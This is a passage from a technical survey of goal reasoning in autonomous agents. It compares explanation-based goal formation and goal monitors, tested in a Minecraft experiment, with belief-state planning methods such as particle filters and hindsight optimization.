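ARTUE's rules can produce a new goal even when the agent can't remove the cause. A rule for the satellite could assign its remaining targets to another satellite, and a rule for the storm gives the ship the goal of taking shelter. A rule applies only if one of the agent's beliefs matches the rule's condition. If the agent concludes only that something hostile is nearby, a rule about submarines won't apply, even if the attacker was a submarine. The designers therefore have to write the rules and the domain model in the same vocabulary.

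The two methods also need different amounts of detail from an explanation. The later version of DiscoverHistory can leave parts of an explanation blank, such as who performed an action. "Someone has laid a mine in the lane" is specific enough for a rule that sends a vehicle to sweep the lane, but the agent has to work out who laid the mine before it can form the goal of catching them.

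## How a mistaken explanation leads to a mistaken goal

A false explanation can give an agent the wrong goal even if every later step of its reasoning is correct. The argument has four premises:

1. The agent acts on one explanation at a time.
2. It derives its goal from the cause that this explanation names.
3. Its observations often fit more than one cause.
4. Different causes call for different goals.

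If all four are true, the agent will sometimes choose a false cause and then derive exactly the right goal for it.

Most of the agents described so far meet these premises. DHAgent takes the first of several equally short explanations, and the squad robot built by Gillespie and colleagues passes only its most plausible explanation to the component that infers its teammates' plans. An agent that removes causes takes its goal directly from the explanation, and ARTUE's rules apply only to situations the agent believes it is in. Several causes usually fit because DiscoverHistory tests whether a history is coherent, and a false history can be coherent too. The fourth premise has exceptions. For example, a rover digs whether its pit is deep or shallow.

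Suppose an agent explains an anomaly d by a cause c and adopts the goal ¬c in order to remove that cause. If c is false, ¬c is already true, and the agent works towards it only because it believes c. Meanwhile, the real cause of d remains. Sometimes the agent just wastes time, like a robot that goes to close a window that is already shut, but it can also do damage. If a warship's agent blames a submarine when a vessel has actually struck a mine, the hunt for the submarine may take more ships through the minefield.

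Better rules for choosing goals wouldn't prevent this. Gillespie and colleagues planned to have an expert write the criteria for changing the squad robot's goal, partly because switching to an incorrect goal could harm the squad's mission. An expert can make sure the robot takes cover whenever it infers sniper fire, but the robot will then also take cover when that inference is wrong.

### Where the mistake comes from

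The warship's agent considered the true cause but chose another explanation. More evidence, such as a report that other ships had found mines nearby, could have corrected this mistake. Mistakes are harder to correct when the agent identifies the right kind of cause but the wrong time, has no description of the true cause, or starts from a false observation.

A demonstration with the squad robot shows how an agent can misjudge when an event happened. The robot already believed that an unknown person had fired a shot when it heard a soldier call out "Man down". DiscoverHistory produced two explanations. In one, the shot had just hit someone. In the other, someone had been injured since before the history began, and the soldier was only now commenting on it. These explanations suggest different responses. If the injury is new, the robot should expect more shooting and take cover, but if it is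 old, helping the casualty may be more urgent.

The robot couldn't yet choose its own goals, so the demonstration didn't test how it would have responded. It did show how long the uncertainty can last. Two soldiers had already changed their goals, but the robot couldn't tell at first. It concluded that they were responding to a sniper only after further observations, including one soldier taking up a defensive position by a tree. A robot that chose a goal immediately would have lacked this evidence.

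An agent whose domain model lacks the true cause can still find a plausible explanation. Suppose a satellite breaks a lens by photographing an object that is too bright. If the agent's model includes supernovas that damage instruments but not the danger of photographing bright objects, the agent may blame a supernova and adopt the goal of turning its other instruments away from it. The satellite will then break another lens the next time it photographs an object that bright.

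Because Molineaux and Aha treat observations as certain, a faulty sensor can mislead an agent even if its model is perfect. Suppose a robot is waiting beside an open door and its camera wrongly reports that the door is shut. DiscoverHistory has to assume that something shut it, perhaps a draught after a colleague opened a window. The robot may then set off to close the window. When the camera next reports correctly that the door is open, the program has to assume that something reopened it. The history now contains several events that never happened, and the program can't remove them because the false reading would then be unexplained. The 2012 agent would discard the false reading only if a search failed and it started a new history.

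An early mistake can also affect how an agent interprets later evidence. The squad robot uses its prediction of the soldiers' plan to help infer what they are doing, which speeds up the search for explanations if the prediction is correct. If the prediction is wrong, the robot may interpret an ambiguous movement as a step in the predicted plan and then treat that step as further evidence for the plan.

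### A skeleton or a trap

Dannenhauer, Molineaux and Cox (2019), in *Explanation-based Goal Monitors for Autonomous Agents*, tested what happens when an agent acts on a mistaken explanation. Their agent controls Steve, a character in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, who has to collect seven pieces of wood by chopping down trees. The agent knows where the trees are, but there are hidden dangers on the way.

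When Steve's health unexpectedly drops, DiscoverHistory finds two explanations:

- A skeleton archer was on an adjacent tile and shot him.
- An arrow trap was on an adjacent tile and he set it off.

Each explanation assumes one hidden fact and adds one event, so the agent can't choose between them by counting assumptions or events. It can see a skeleton or a trap only if it performs a sensing action while Steve is facing the right way.

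The agent forms the goal of removing whatever cause its explanation gives. If the explanation is a skeleton on the adjacent tile, Steve has to shoot the skeleton with a bow, and if it is a trap there, he has to disarm the trap with an axe. In the experiment, the agent went after the skeleton first.

### How goal monitors work

Dannenhauer and colleagues proposed explanation-based goal monitors, which keep each goal linked to the hypothesis that justifies it. The agent can then drop the goal if it finds that the hypothesis is false, or switch to another goal if it confirms a rival hypothesis.

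The idea developed from earlier plan monitors. In *Rationale-Based Visual Planning Monitors for Cognitive Systems*, Dannenhauer and Cox had a planner create monitors that made the agent's vision system react only to changes that mattered for its current planning decisions. Such a monitor can detect that a plan needs to change, for example because something is blocking the way to the skeleton, while a goal monitor can detect that there is no longer any reason to go after the skeleton.

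A goal monitor has three parts and can be written as

(p, gₐ, g).

Here p is a hidden fact assumed by one of the explanations, g is the goal that the agent formed from that explanation, and gₐ is an abstract goal of responding to the anomaly. The agent treats the goals from the rival explanations as subgoals of gₐ. For Steve, it creates two monitors:

| Monitor | Assumed fact p | Goal g |
|---|---|---|
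| m₁ | There is a skeleton on an adjacent tile | No skeleton on that tile |
| m₂ | There is a trap on an adjacent tile | No trap on that tile |

The agent uses one algorithm to create the monitors and another to check them. The first receives gₐ and the list of hypotheses, and works as follows:

1. Sort the hypotheses, for example by how likely or how dangerous they are.
2. Form a goal for each hypothesis and add it to the subgoals of gₐ.
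3. If the agent has decided to monitor that goal, create a monitor for every fact that the hypothesis assumes.
4. Make the first subgoal the current goal.

The second algorithm goes through the monitors and compares each assumed fact p with the agent's current beliefs:

1. If the agent believes p, make g the current goal.
2. If the agent believes that p is false, remove g from the subgoals. If g was the current goal, switch to the first subgoal that remains.

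If no subgoals remain, the agent abandons gₐ. If it has no belief about p either way, it leaves the goals as they are.

If Steve turns to the adjacent tile, ready to shoot, and there is no skeleton, monitor m₁ makes the agent drop its goal and go after the trap instead. If Steve notices the trap earlier, m₂ makes the agent switch at once, without first ruling out the skeleton. The agent still pursues only one goal at a time, but it keeps the rival explanation available. Truth maintenance systems similarly link conclusions to the assumptions behind them.

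### When explaining was worse than ignoring

The experiment compared three agents.

| Agent | Response to an unexpected loss of health |
|---|---|
| PLAgent | Ignores it and continues with the original plan |
| EXAgent | Explains it and persists with the first goal it forms |
| GMAgent | Explains it and uses goal monitors to change or drop the goal |

Each problem took place on a 10 × 10 grid with seven trees and five skeletons. Dannenhauer and colleagues varied the difficulty by placing zero, two, four or six traps. They generated 50 random problems for each number of traps and gave all three agents the same problems.

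Steve started with 30 points of health and lost two each time an arrow hit him while he was next to a skeleton or trap, so it took 15 arrows to kill him. He had three lives. After each death he lost his possessions and went back to the first tile, but the trees he had already harvested still counted. The score depended on how many trees he harvested in total.

Without traps, EXAgent and GMAgent did almost equally well. Only a skeleton could have shot Steve, so the first explanation was always right and GMAgent didn't need to switch goals. GMAgent did better when there were traps. If it didn't find a skeleton, or if it saw evidence of a trap, it switched goals and disarmed the trap. EXAgent kept trying to kill a skeleton, and Steve died before he could deal with the trap.

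With six traps, EXAgent did slightly worse than PLAgent, which did not try to explain anything. Dannenhauer and colleagues attribute this to the time EXAgent wasted on the wrong goal while Steve took more damage. PLAgent also left the danger in place, but it kept collecting wood. An explanation is therefore not always better than none, even when it is plausible and the agent derives a goal that fits it.

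The numbers of hazards may explain why this happened with six traps. If Steve was equally likely to run into any of the hazards, the skeleton explanation would have been right about 71% of the time with two traps, 56% with four and 45% with six. With six traps, an agent that always blamed a skeleton would therefore have been wrong more often than right. The actual chances also depended on where the hazards were, and a single skeleton could have shot Steve several times.

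PLAgent's lead over EXAgent was small, and Dannenhauer and colleagues report no test of statistical significance, so the difference may be due to chance. Even if the two agents were equally good, EXAgent would have gained nothing from its explanations at that level. But in the 2012 experiments, explanation helped whenever there were hazards. Those agents had fixed tasks, so a false explanation could give them a bad plan but not a new goal.

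The comparison between EXAgent and GMAgent shows that reconsidering a goal helps, but EXAgent is a fairly weak baseline. An agent that gave up on the skeleton after a fixed number of steps might have avoided much of the damage without any monitors. The choice of problems also favoured GMAgent. Dannenhauer and colleagues varied the traps but not the skeletons because the two explaining agents behave alike when a skeleton is the cause. Each increase in difficulty therefore added cases in which the first guess was wrong.

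Only two kinds of event could reduce Steve's health in the experiment. In the full game, he can also lose health by falling into lava or going hungry. If hunger had been possible but missing from the model, GMAgent could have ruled out the skeleton and the trap and then abandoned the abstract goal. That would have been better than hunting skeletons, but it would not have relieved Steve's hunger.

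The agents also had no probabilities for the two explanations. Dannenhauer and colleagues suggest that future agents could calculate how likely each explanation is and update those probabilities as new evidence arrives. An agent that knew how many traps there were could then have tried the trap explanation first when there were six.

### What a goal monitor cannot tell

A goal monitor checks whether an assumed fact is true now, but the explanation is about the past. In Dannenhauer and colleagues' example, the agent assumes that a skeleton was present at time 1 and attacked at time 8. If the skeleton has since walked away, the agent will find an empty tile and conclude that it should deal with a trap. The agent is right to stop attacking the empty tile, but the skeleton may still have fired the arrow, and there may be no trap.

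Seeing a trap doesn't prove that the trap was the cause either. With 11 hazards on a grid of 100 tiles, Steve could easily have been near both a trap and a skeleton. The second algorithm would make the agent switch to the trap as soon as it saw one, even if a skeleton was still shooting at Steve. In this world the mistake might not be serious, because an active trap is worth disarming anyway. It would be more serious in a world where the other possible cause was present but harmless.

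The algorithm also has trouble with explanations that assume several facts. Suppose a robot explains a shut door by assuming that a window is open and that the wind is strong. If either assumption is false, the explanation fails, so the robot is right to drop the goal. But it would also switch to the goal as soon as it confirmed one assumption, even though an open window doesn't show that the wind is strong. The Minecraft experiment couldn't reveal this problem because each explanation assumed only one fact.

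The agent can also mistake success for a refutation of its explanation. After Steve kills a skeleton, the agent believes that there is no skeleton on the tile, just as it would if there had never been one. As written, the algorithm would then remove the skeleton goal and switch to the trap goal. To stop after killing the skeleton, the agent would need to record why the skeleton is gone. Its architecture has a separate step that removes achieved goals, but removing the skeleton goal isn't enough if the trap goal stays on the list.

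### Looking before acting

An agent can avoid some of these mistakes by gathering evidence before it chooses a goal, because a good test leaves fewer causes that fit the observations. In the Minecraft world, Steve could have looked at the neighbouring tiles before preparing to fight. The experiment didn't include an agent that did this, so it is unclear how much of GMAgent's advantage one would have matched.

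Hanheide, Göbelbecker and colleagues, in *Robot task planning and explanation in open and uncertain worlds*, describe a robot called Dora that checks its explanations. In their example, Dora has to find a copy of a magazine in an unfamiliar office building. It searches a meeting room and then an office, but doesn't see the magazine in either. It then looks for extra assumptions under which its original plan would have led to what it actually observed. The explanation it finds has four parts:

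- Meeting rooms usually have containers in them.
- These containers usually have magazines in them.
- There is a container in this meeting room.
- The magazine is in that container.

Dora sets itself the goal of verifying each assumption before accepting this explanation. It plans to find a person and ask four questions. If the person answers yes to a question, Dora can update what it knows, either about this room or about meeting rooms in general.

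In Dora's planning model, the whole verification plan has a cost of 68 units, including travel, compared with 200 for searching a room. But the plan relies on someone being in the room to answer, and Dora gives this a probability of only 0.2. The person could also be mistaken, in which case Dora would replace a doubtful assumption with a false belief.

An agent also has to consider how reliable its own sensors are, particularly when it fails to find something. Dora's model assumes that it detects a person who is present with a probability of 0.7 and falsely detects one who is absent with a probability of 0.001. If there is a 50% chance that someone is there, a detection raises this to more than 99%. A failure to detect anyone lowers it only to

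(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.999) ≈ 0.23.

If Steve's vision were equally unreliable and GMAgent started with even odds, it would be wrong 23% of the time when it dropped the skeleton goal after one failed look. A second failed look would reduce this to about 8% if the errors were independent. Confirming a hypothesis therefore takes much less effort here than refuting one.

Testing an explanation before choosing a goal is most useful when the test takes little effort, the wrong goal would have serious consequences, and the agent has time to test. A robot under fire may not have time to find out who is shooting. Some causes, such as a gust of wind that has died down, also leave no evidence.

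### One response for several causes

If an agent can't find out which cause is right, it can look for a response that works for all the likely ones. *Action Failure Recovery via Model-Based Diagnosis and Conformant Planning* (Micalizio, 2013) recommends this approach for an agent whose action has failed. A conformant planner searches for a single sequence of actions that works from every state the agent might be in, without relying on further observations. If it finds one, the agent can carry it out whatever caused the failure.

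For Steve, the simplest such response would be to move away and then approach the tree from another side, since both kinds of hazard harm him only when he is next to them. PLAgent accidentally did something a little like this when it ignored the danger and kept going, although its route could have taken Steve past other hazards or back past the same one.

A response that suits every possible cause often takes more effort than the best response to the true one. For example, a rover may be in a pit or out of energy. If it can recharge where it stands, it could recharge, dig and then drive on in either case. But it would waste time recharging if it were only in a pit, and waste effort digging if it had only run out of energy. No single plan works if one possible cause requires an agent to stay still and another requires it to leave. The agent then has to choose between staying and leaving, or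 gather more evidence.

Micalizio's method searches for a repair that overcomes the causes of the failure and still meets the agent's commitments to its teammates. Without this second condition, a recovery plan could solve the agent's own problem by abandoning a task on which another agent depends.

A conformant plan protects the agent only against causes it has considered. If Steve hasn't considered hunger, a plan that works for both skeletons and traps may still be useless. A conformant plan can still help when the agent is wrong about timing, as long as its candidate explanations include the different possible times. For example, the squad robot could move an injured soldier behind cover, which makes sense whether the injury is old or new.

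The squad robot can tolerate some small mistakes. Its plan recogniser compares the actions inferred by DiscoverHistory with a library of known plans and picks the closest match, even if some actions are missing, mislabelled or superfluous. If the explanation wrongly includes one soldier's movement, the robot may still recognise the squad's plan correctly. A mistake about something central, such as whether there is a sniper, is more likely to change which plan it picks.

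### Taking back an assumption

Molineaux and colleagues acknowledge that DHAgent sometimes chooses an incorrect explanation. It withdraws assumptions that later observations contradict, so it still acts on one explanation at a time but can replace the one it started with. Suppose a rover's motor has failed, but the rover concludes that it is stuck in a pit. It digs, tries to drive and finds that it still hasn't moved. If its model predicts that digging would have freed it, the pit no longer explains the observations, and the rover can consider the motor instead.

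An agent that retracts an explanation only when a contradiction appears does no extra work until then, but it may already have spent resources on the wrong goal. Some wrong goals also never lead to a contradiction. If a colleague shuts a door by hand and a robot attributes this to an open window, the robot may close off the route to the window and never learn that the window was shut. Retraction also can't undo some actions, such as using up a satellite's fuel to turn it away from an imagined supernova.

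When an agent withdraws an assumption, it also has to drop any goal it formed from that assumption. DHAgent makes a new plan whenever it changes its explanation, but its tasks come from outside, so it doesn't have to decide whether they still make sense. An agent that forms its own goals has to make that decision. For example, a rover that first assumed there was a pit but now concludes that its motor failed should also cancel the pit warning it was about to send to the other rovers. To do this, it has to remember that the pit was the reason for the warning.

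## Weighing many possible worlds instead of adopting one explanation

DHAgent acts as though one explanation were true until an observation contradicts it. Another kind of agent assigns a probability to every state the world might be in, updates these probabilities after each observation, and picks the action that does best on average, so it never has to decide what happened. Some planning researchers argue that such an agent needs no separate component for explaining anomalies or forming goals.

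### Updating a belief state

A belief state b gives each possible state s a probability b(s). When the agent takes action a and then receives observation o, it calculates a new belief state b′. Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018), in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, write the update as

b′(s′) = η · Z(s′, a, o) · Σₛ Ω(s, a, s′) · b(s).

Ω(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads from s to s′, so the sum is the predicted probability of s′ before the agent observes o. Z(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o in s′, and η scales the results so that they add up to 1. The same update handles anomalies, which are observations to which the agent assigned a low probability, and they usually change the probabilities a lot.

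Take Steve, the Minecraft character who has lost health to an arrow, and suppose that the cause is either a skeleton on the adjacent tile, with probability 0.7, or a trap there, with probability 0.3. Steve looks and sees no skeleton. A look reveals a real skeleton 80% of the time, so it misses one with probability 0.2. The probability of a skeleton is now

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1) = 0.14 / 0.44 ≈ 0.32.

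The trap is now the more likely explanation, with a probability of 0.68. But the best goal also depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose the agent loses 10 points for ignoring a real skeleton and 2 for ignoring a real trap.

| Steve's first goal | The possible mistake | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Kill the skeleton | Ignoring a real trap | 0.68 × 2 ≈ 1.4 |
| Disarm the trap | Ignoring a real skeleton | 0.32 × 10 ≈ 3.2 |

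Steve should still deal with the skeleton first, although there probably isn't one. An agent that always acted on the most likely explanation would switch to the trap now, one look too early. The trap should come first only if the probability of a skeleton, p, is below 1/6, which is when 10p is less than 2(1 − p). If Steve looks again and still sees nothing, and the errors are independent, p falls to about 0.09 and he should switch to the trap.

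### Tracking the possibilities with particles

An exact update has to go through every state, which is easy with two states but infeasible with the rover grid's 2¹⁰⁸ possible worlds. The agent could store 108 separate probabilities instead if the hazards were independent, but a single observation can make them dependent. For example, a rover that fails to move may be in a pit or have a broken motor, and evidence against one explanation then counts as evidence for the other.

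A particle filter approximates the belief state with a limited number of sample states, called particles. Silver and Veness, in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, describe a simple version that needs only a simulator of the world:

1. Draw K particles at random from the initial probabilities.
2. After a real action and a real observation, pick one of the particles at random and simulate the same action from that state.
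3. If the simulated observation matches the real one, keep the resulting state as a new particle. Otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat until there are K new particles.

With 1,000 particles, Steve's agent would start with about 700 that contain a skeleton and 300 that contain a trap. After the failed look, it would need about 2,270 simulations to collect 1,000 matches, and about 320 of the matches would contain a skeleton. The agent gets nearly the same answer as before without using the formula. Silver and Veness's planner, POMCP, used this method in a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ states.

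The method has trouble with rare causes, which are often behind anomalies. If a cause has a probability of 1%, the chance that none of 30 particles contains it is 74%. If none does and the anomaly occurs, no simulation matches the observation and step 4 never ends. The program that kept 10 or 30 explanations in the patrol world could run out of them in a similar way.

Less extreme surprises can cause errors too. If a rover has 30 particles and each location has a 10% chance of containing a pit, about three particles have a pit at L0. Once the rover gets stuck there, all its new particles are copies of those three. If all three have firm ground at L1, the agent becomes certain that L1 is firm, although the risk of a pit there is still 10%. Silver and Veness recommend adding new particles, for instance by randomly changing existing ones. This restores some variety, but a random change is unlikely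 to introduce the one hidden fact that explains the observation. DiscoverHistory searches for that fact directly by working backwards from the contradiction.

### Planning with hindsight

The agent still has to choose an action that suits many possible worlds at once. A common method is hindsight optimization, which researchers in scheduling and networking developed and Yoon, Fern and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight*, brought into planning. McKenney and Ruml give the procedure in this form:

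1. Sample N states from the belief state, and settle in advance how any chance events in each one will turn out.
2. For each action the agent could take now, simulate that action in every sample.
3. From each resulting state, run an ordinary planner that knows everything about that sample, and record the cost of the best plan it finds within a fixed number of steps.
4. Average the costs for each action and take the action with the lowest average.

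The agent then observes the result, updates its belief state and starts again. Each run of the planner takes place in a fully known world, so the planner never has to reason about uncertainty. But it has to run once for every combination of action and sample, and Yoon, Ruml and colleagues call the approach "computationally very expensive" in *Improving Determinization in Hindsight for On-line Probabilistic Planning*.

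The method is also too optimistic. Kiesel, Burns and colleagues (2013), in *Open World Planning for Robots via Hindsight Optimization*, explain that it swaps two operations. The agent wants the plan A with the lowest expected cost,

min over A of E[cost(A)],

but the method calculates the expected cost of the best plan for each world,

E[min over A of cost(A)].

In Steve's case, the best single goal has an expected loss of 1.4. If the planner can choose a different goal in each sampled world, it picks the right one every time and the expected loss is zero.

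### When another look is worth the trouble

Steve could look at the tile a second time before he reaches for a weapon. If he sees a skeleton, he knows what to do and loses nothing. If he doesn't, he goes for the trap. The chance that a skeleton is there and he misses it is 0.32 × 0.2, or about 0.064. The second look reduces his expected loss from 1.4 to about 0.64, so it is worthwhile if looking loses him less than about 0.7 points.

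Hindsight optimization can't determine whether gathering information is worthwhile, because it assumes that the agent will soon know everything. Arora and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiger behind one of two doors. Opening the tiger's door earns nothing, opening the other door earns 100 points, and listening loses 1 point but reveals where the tiger is. Choosing a door at random earns 50 points on average, while listening first earns 99. They argue that an agent using hindsight optimization never listens, because it plans as if it will know where the tiger is without listening.

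That is true of a planner that finds the best plan for each sampled world and adopts the most common first step. The four-step procedure and Arora and colleagues' printed formula would both choose listening, however, because they score every available action and listening scores 99. Listening scores that high only because both wrongly treat the tiger's location as known after the first action, whatever that action is. If standing still carried no penalty, it would score 100, and the agent might stand still forever.

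Kiesel and colleagues reduce the problem by forbidding the agent to act on a guess before checking it. If a rescue robot's planner guesses that an injured person is in a room, any plan to report that person must include looking first. They tested the method on making a three-egg omelette, in which white eggs were bad with probability 0.5 and brown eggs with probability 0.1. Their planner did better than a hand-written controller that sniffed after every egg, especially when the eggs were brown. They think the planner saved effort by putting several brown eggs into the bowl before sniffing.

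Other planners account for what the agent will learn as it acts. POMCP simulates future observations as well as future states, and bases each simulated decision only on what the agent would have observed by then. With an accurate belief state and enough simulations, its choices approach the best possible ones. Paredes and Ruml acknowledge that hindsight optimization has no such guarantee, however many worlds it samples. The robot in *Online Replanning in Belief Space for Partially Observable* (2019) searches through belief states, so it can choose actions to reduce its uncertainty about where things are.

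### The case against separate components

Paredes and Ruml argue that a planner that maximises points, rather than pursuing a fixed goal, might have done as well as ARTUE. The planners that ARTUE had beaten were tied to a fixed goal.

One experiment used a small grid world modelled on Battle of Survival. Delivering food to the base earns 50 points, each step loses 1, and being in the same place as an enemy loses 10. The planner, which uses hindsight optimization, received no list of goals and no rules for choosing them. In one test, the harvesting vehicle was heading for food at position 7 when it found some at position 4 and took that back to the base instead. In another, the planner sent a defender with the harvester before seeing any enemy, because some of the sampled worlds contained one nearby. In a third, the harvester gave up on food that turned out to be walled in.

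Paredes and Ruml suggest that the planner forms goals implicitly. When it samples a world that contains food close to the base, fetching that food becomes one of the plans it evaluates, so it chooses between goals by comparing the plans' averages. The tests were only demonstrations. Two of the three used a single map, and none included a competing agent. Paredes and Ruml also don't claim that one planner could handle very large problems, such as those of a battalion commander. For these they suggest several planners working at different levels of detail.

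Their argument targeted the component that chooses goals. They mention that ARTUE also has a sophisticated component for estimating the state of the world, but write that "this is not our concern here". McKenney and Ruml extended the argument to explanation. In their view, an agent that updates a belief state is already detecting and explaining anomalies, and a planner that minimises cost can do the rest.

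### Hunting submarines without a rule for it

To support this, McKenney and Ruml designed a world closer to ARTUE's naval scenarios. The agent's navy ship protects four cargo ships on a 7 × 7 grid from one to three hidden submarines, which it can detect only from an adjacent space. The agent loses 1 point for moving, 10 for a hit on its own ship, 40 for losing that ship, 20 for a hit on a cargo ship, and 80 for losing a cargo ship. Its belief state had 30 particles, and its planner searched five steps ahead in 30 sampled worlds.

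They compared this agent with six other strategies on 200 random worlds, with three trials of 30 time steps in each.

| Strategy | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Static | Stays where it is |
| Random | Moves at random |
| Patrol | Travels around a fixed rectangle |
| Reactive | Patrols, but moves to protect a nearby cargo ship after an attack |
| Paranoid | Uses hindsight optimization but never updates its belief state |
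| Omniscient | Uses the same planner but can see every submarine |

The hindsight agent had a lower average cost than every strategy except Omniscient, which had information that no real agent would have. It also began to patrol and to destroy submarines without being given a goal or rule for either. In one example, it at first believed there were no submarines and stayed still to avoid the cost of moving. When two cargo ships came under attack at once, it revised its beliefs and changed its behaviour. Its model of the submarines was slightly wrong. It assumed that each submarine picked a cargo ship at random and hunted that ship until it sank, but they actually switched to whichever ship they could intercept sooner.

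McKenney and Ruml conclude that hindsight optimization works "just as well as" goal-driven autonomy, but they didn't run ARTUE. They compared their agent with strategies similar to the planners that ARTUE had beaten in a different simulator. Two agents that both beat weak opponents may still perform very differently. McKenney and Ruml also left for later a scenario in which the ship could rescue people, one of the situations that had called for a new goal in ARTUE's tests.

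The small grid also matters because the number of possible move sequences grows quickly as the agent looks further ahead. With five possible moves at each step, looking five steps beyond the first move in 30 worlds means up to about 470,000 sequences for a single decision. Looking ten steps beyond it raises this to about 1.5 billion. Efficient search avoids much of this work, but the agent also had unlimited time to think, and the world did not change while it did so.

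The results are better evidence against a separate goal component than against explanation. The large improvement from Reactive to Paranoid came from planning in sampled worlds, since Paranoid learned nothing from its observations. The further improvement from Paranoid to the full agent came from updating the belief state to work out where the submarines probably were. When a cargo ship takes damage, particles with no submarine nearby stop matching the observations, and the agent discards them. This is still inference from an observation to a hidden cause, although the agent never records the cause as an explanation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) defends a general version of this point for agents that cannot see their whole environment.

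### Replies from goal reasoning

ARTUE did worse when its designers removed its goal reasoning. McKenney and Ruml respond that an engine also stops when someone removes its carburettor, yet other engines run on fuel injection or electricity. The test shows that ARTUE needs goal reasoning, not that every agent does. The same objection applies to the 2012 experiments with DHAgent. A version without explanation did worse than the full agent, but a planner with a belief state might have matched or outperformed the full agent.

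Goal-reasoning researchers have conceded part of the criticism. Cardona-Rivera, Gardone and colleagues (2022), in *Re-examining the Planning Basis of Goal-driven Autonomy Problems*, write that researchers in their field cannot yet define a goal-driven autonomy problem precisely, or say which features of a problem call for a new goal rather than a new plan. They note that ordinary planners already create subgoals whenever an action has an unmet precondition. They leave open whether every goal-driven autonomy problem can be turned into a planning problem.

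Their own example is an adventure game in which the player sees everything relevant and nothing changes unexpectedly, but new quests keep appearing. A classical planner fails there because it has no systematic way to handle a change of goal. ARTUE's scenarios combined changing goals with inferring hidden causes. The game requires only new goals, whereas DHAgent had to infer hidden causes and never changed its goals.

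A designer who gives a planner costs instead of goals still has to decide what matters. In the naval test, someone had to decide that a cargo ship was worth twice as much as the navy ship. Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning: Foundations, Emerging Applications, and Prospects*, intends goal reasoning for environments too rich for anyone to specify the right goal for every situation in advance, and for agents that are sometimes out of contact with their operators. A list of costs is shorter than a list of goals for every situation, and it lets the planner weigh a rescue against a delivery. But if the designers forget to give a sinking crew any value, the planner will not attempt a rescue, just as ARTUE would not without a rule for rescues.

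### Probabilities with a readable account

An operator can use a belief state to see what may be true now, but not how it came about. Two lines of work from 2025 try to combine probabilities with descriptions people can follow.

Xu, D'Asaro and Dickens (2025), in *A Translation of Probabilistic Event Calculus into Markov Decision Processes*, start from a logical language for narratives. A narrative lists the possible initial states, the actions that may occur and the effects they may have, each with a probability. The original program for this language listed every possible course of events, and their number grows exponentially. Xu and colleagues instead store the probability of each state in a vector p and calculate

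pₜ₊₁ = pₜMₜ,

where the matrix Mₜ contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another at time t. Ten steps with two possible outcomes each allow 1,024 histories but take only ten multiplications.

The translation also lets a program learn which actions earn the most reward. Xu and colleagues convert the result back into rules of the form "perform this action at this time if these facts hold", leaving out conditions that make no difference. An operator can read these rules, but they describe what the agent will do, not what happened out of its sight. To use them, the agent must also know whether the facts hold, and the number of states still doubles with each added true-or-false fact.

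*Causal Artificial Intelligence for Robust Robot Reasoning under Uncertainty* (Cannizzaro, 2025) extends planning with belief states to cases where hidden factors influence both an agent's actions and their results. Suppose a rover learns from old driving records in which the operators slowed down whenever they saw loose soil. Slow drives would then end in wheel slip more often than fast ones, and a planner that didn't know about the soil might conclude that driving slowly causes slip.

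The thesis also develops explanations of a robot's past performance based on what would have happened otherwise. The standard way to predict this begins with abduction, in which the program infers the hidden conditions from what it observed. It then changes the action in its model and predicts the new outcome. For example, to predict whether a slower approach would have kept a cup from falling, it must first infer how slippery the cup was.

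### Which agent needs which method

A belief state is most useful when there are few serious possibilities, their probabilities are roughly known and some mistakes do more harm than others. Steve should go for the skeleton first whether its probability is 0.2 or 0.9, so a rough estimate is enough unless it is close to 1/6. DiscoverHistory also requires numbers, such as its penalty of 10 for an assumption, but they aren't probabilities, so it can't multiply them by the harm a mistake would do.

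Sampling helps less when the probabilities carry little information. Kiesel and colleagues had a simulated robot search 100 random buildings for injured people. When the victims were mostly in one part of the building and the planner knew this, the planner did better than a hand-written controller that explored systematically. When victims were equally likely to be anywhere, the controller did slightly better.

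DiscoverHistory has an advantage when there are many hidden facts and each one is rarely true. The number of particles an agent needs depends on how improbable its observations are. If three independent hazards have all occurred, each with a probability of 1%, only one in a million worlds sampled at the start would contain all three. DiscoverHistory may need only a few refinements for each hazard, however unlikely it was.

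Adopting one explanation also produces a history of events. An agent needs that history if it has to report who laid a mine or learn an event that is missing from its model, but not if it only has to keep cargo ships afloat. An agent could instead store a history with each particle, but an operator might then get 30 conflicting accounts from 30 particles.

The methods can also work together. An agent could track a few dozen particles while its observations remain unsurprising, and search backwards for an explanation only when no particle fits. Dora, the robot that looked for a magazine, already divides the work in a similar way. Hanheide and colleagues organise its knowledge in three layers, with facts about particular rooms and objects at the bottom, common-sense knowledge about such places in the middle, and diagnostic knowledge at the top. Dora plans with uncertain knowledge from the lower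 two layers, and when a task fails, it can use the diagnostic layer to revise that knowledge.
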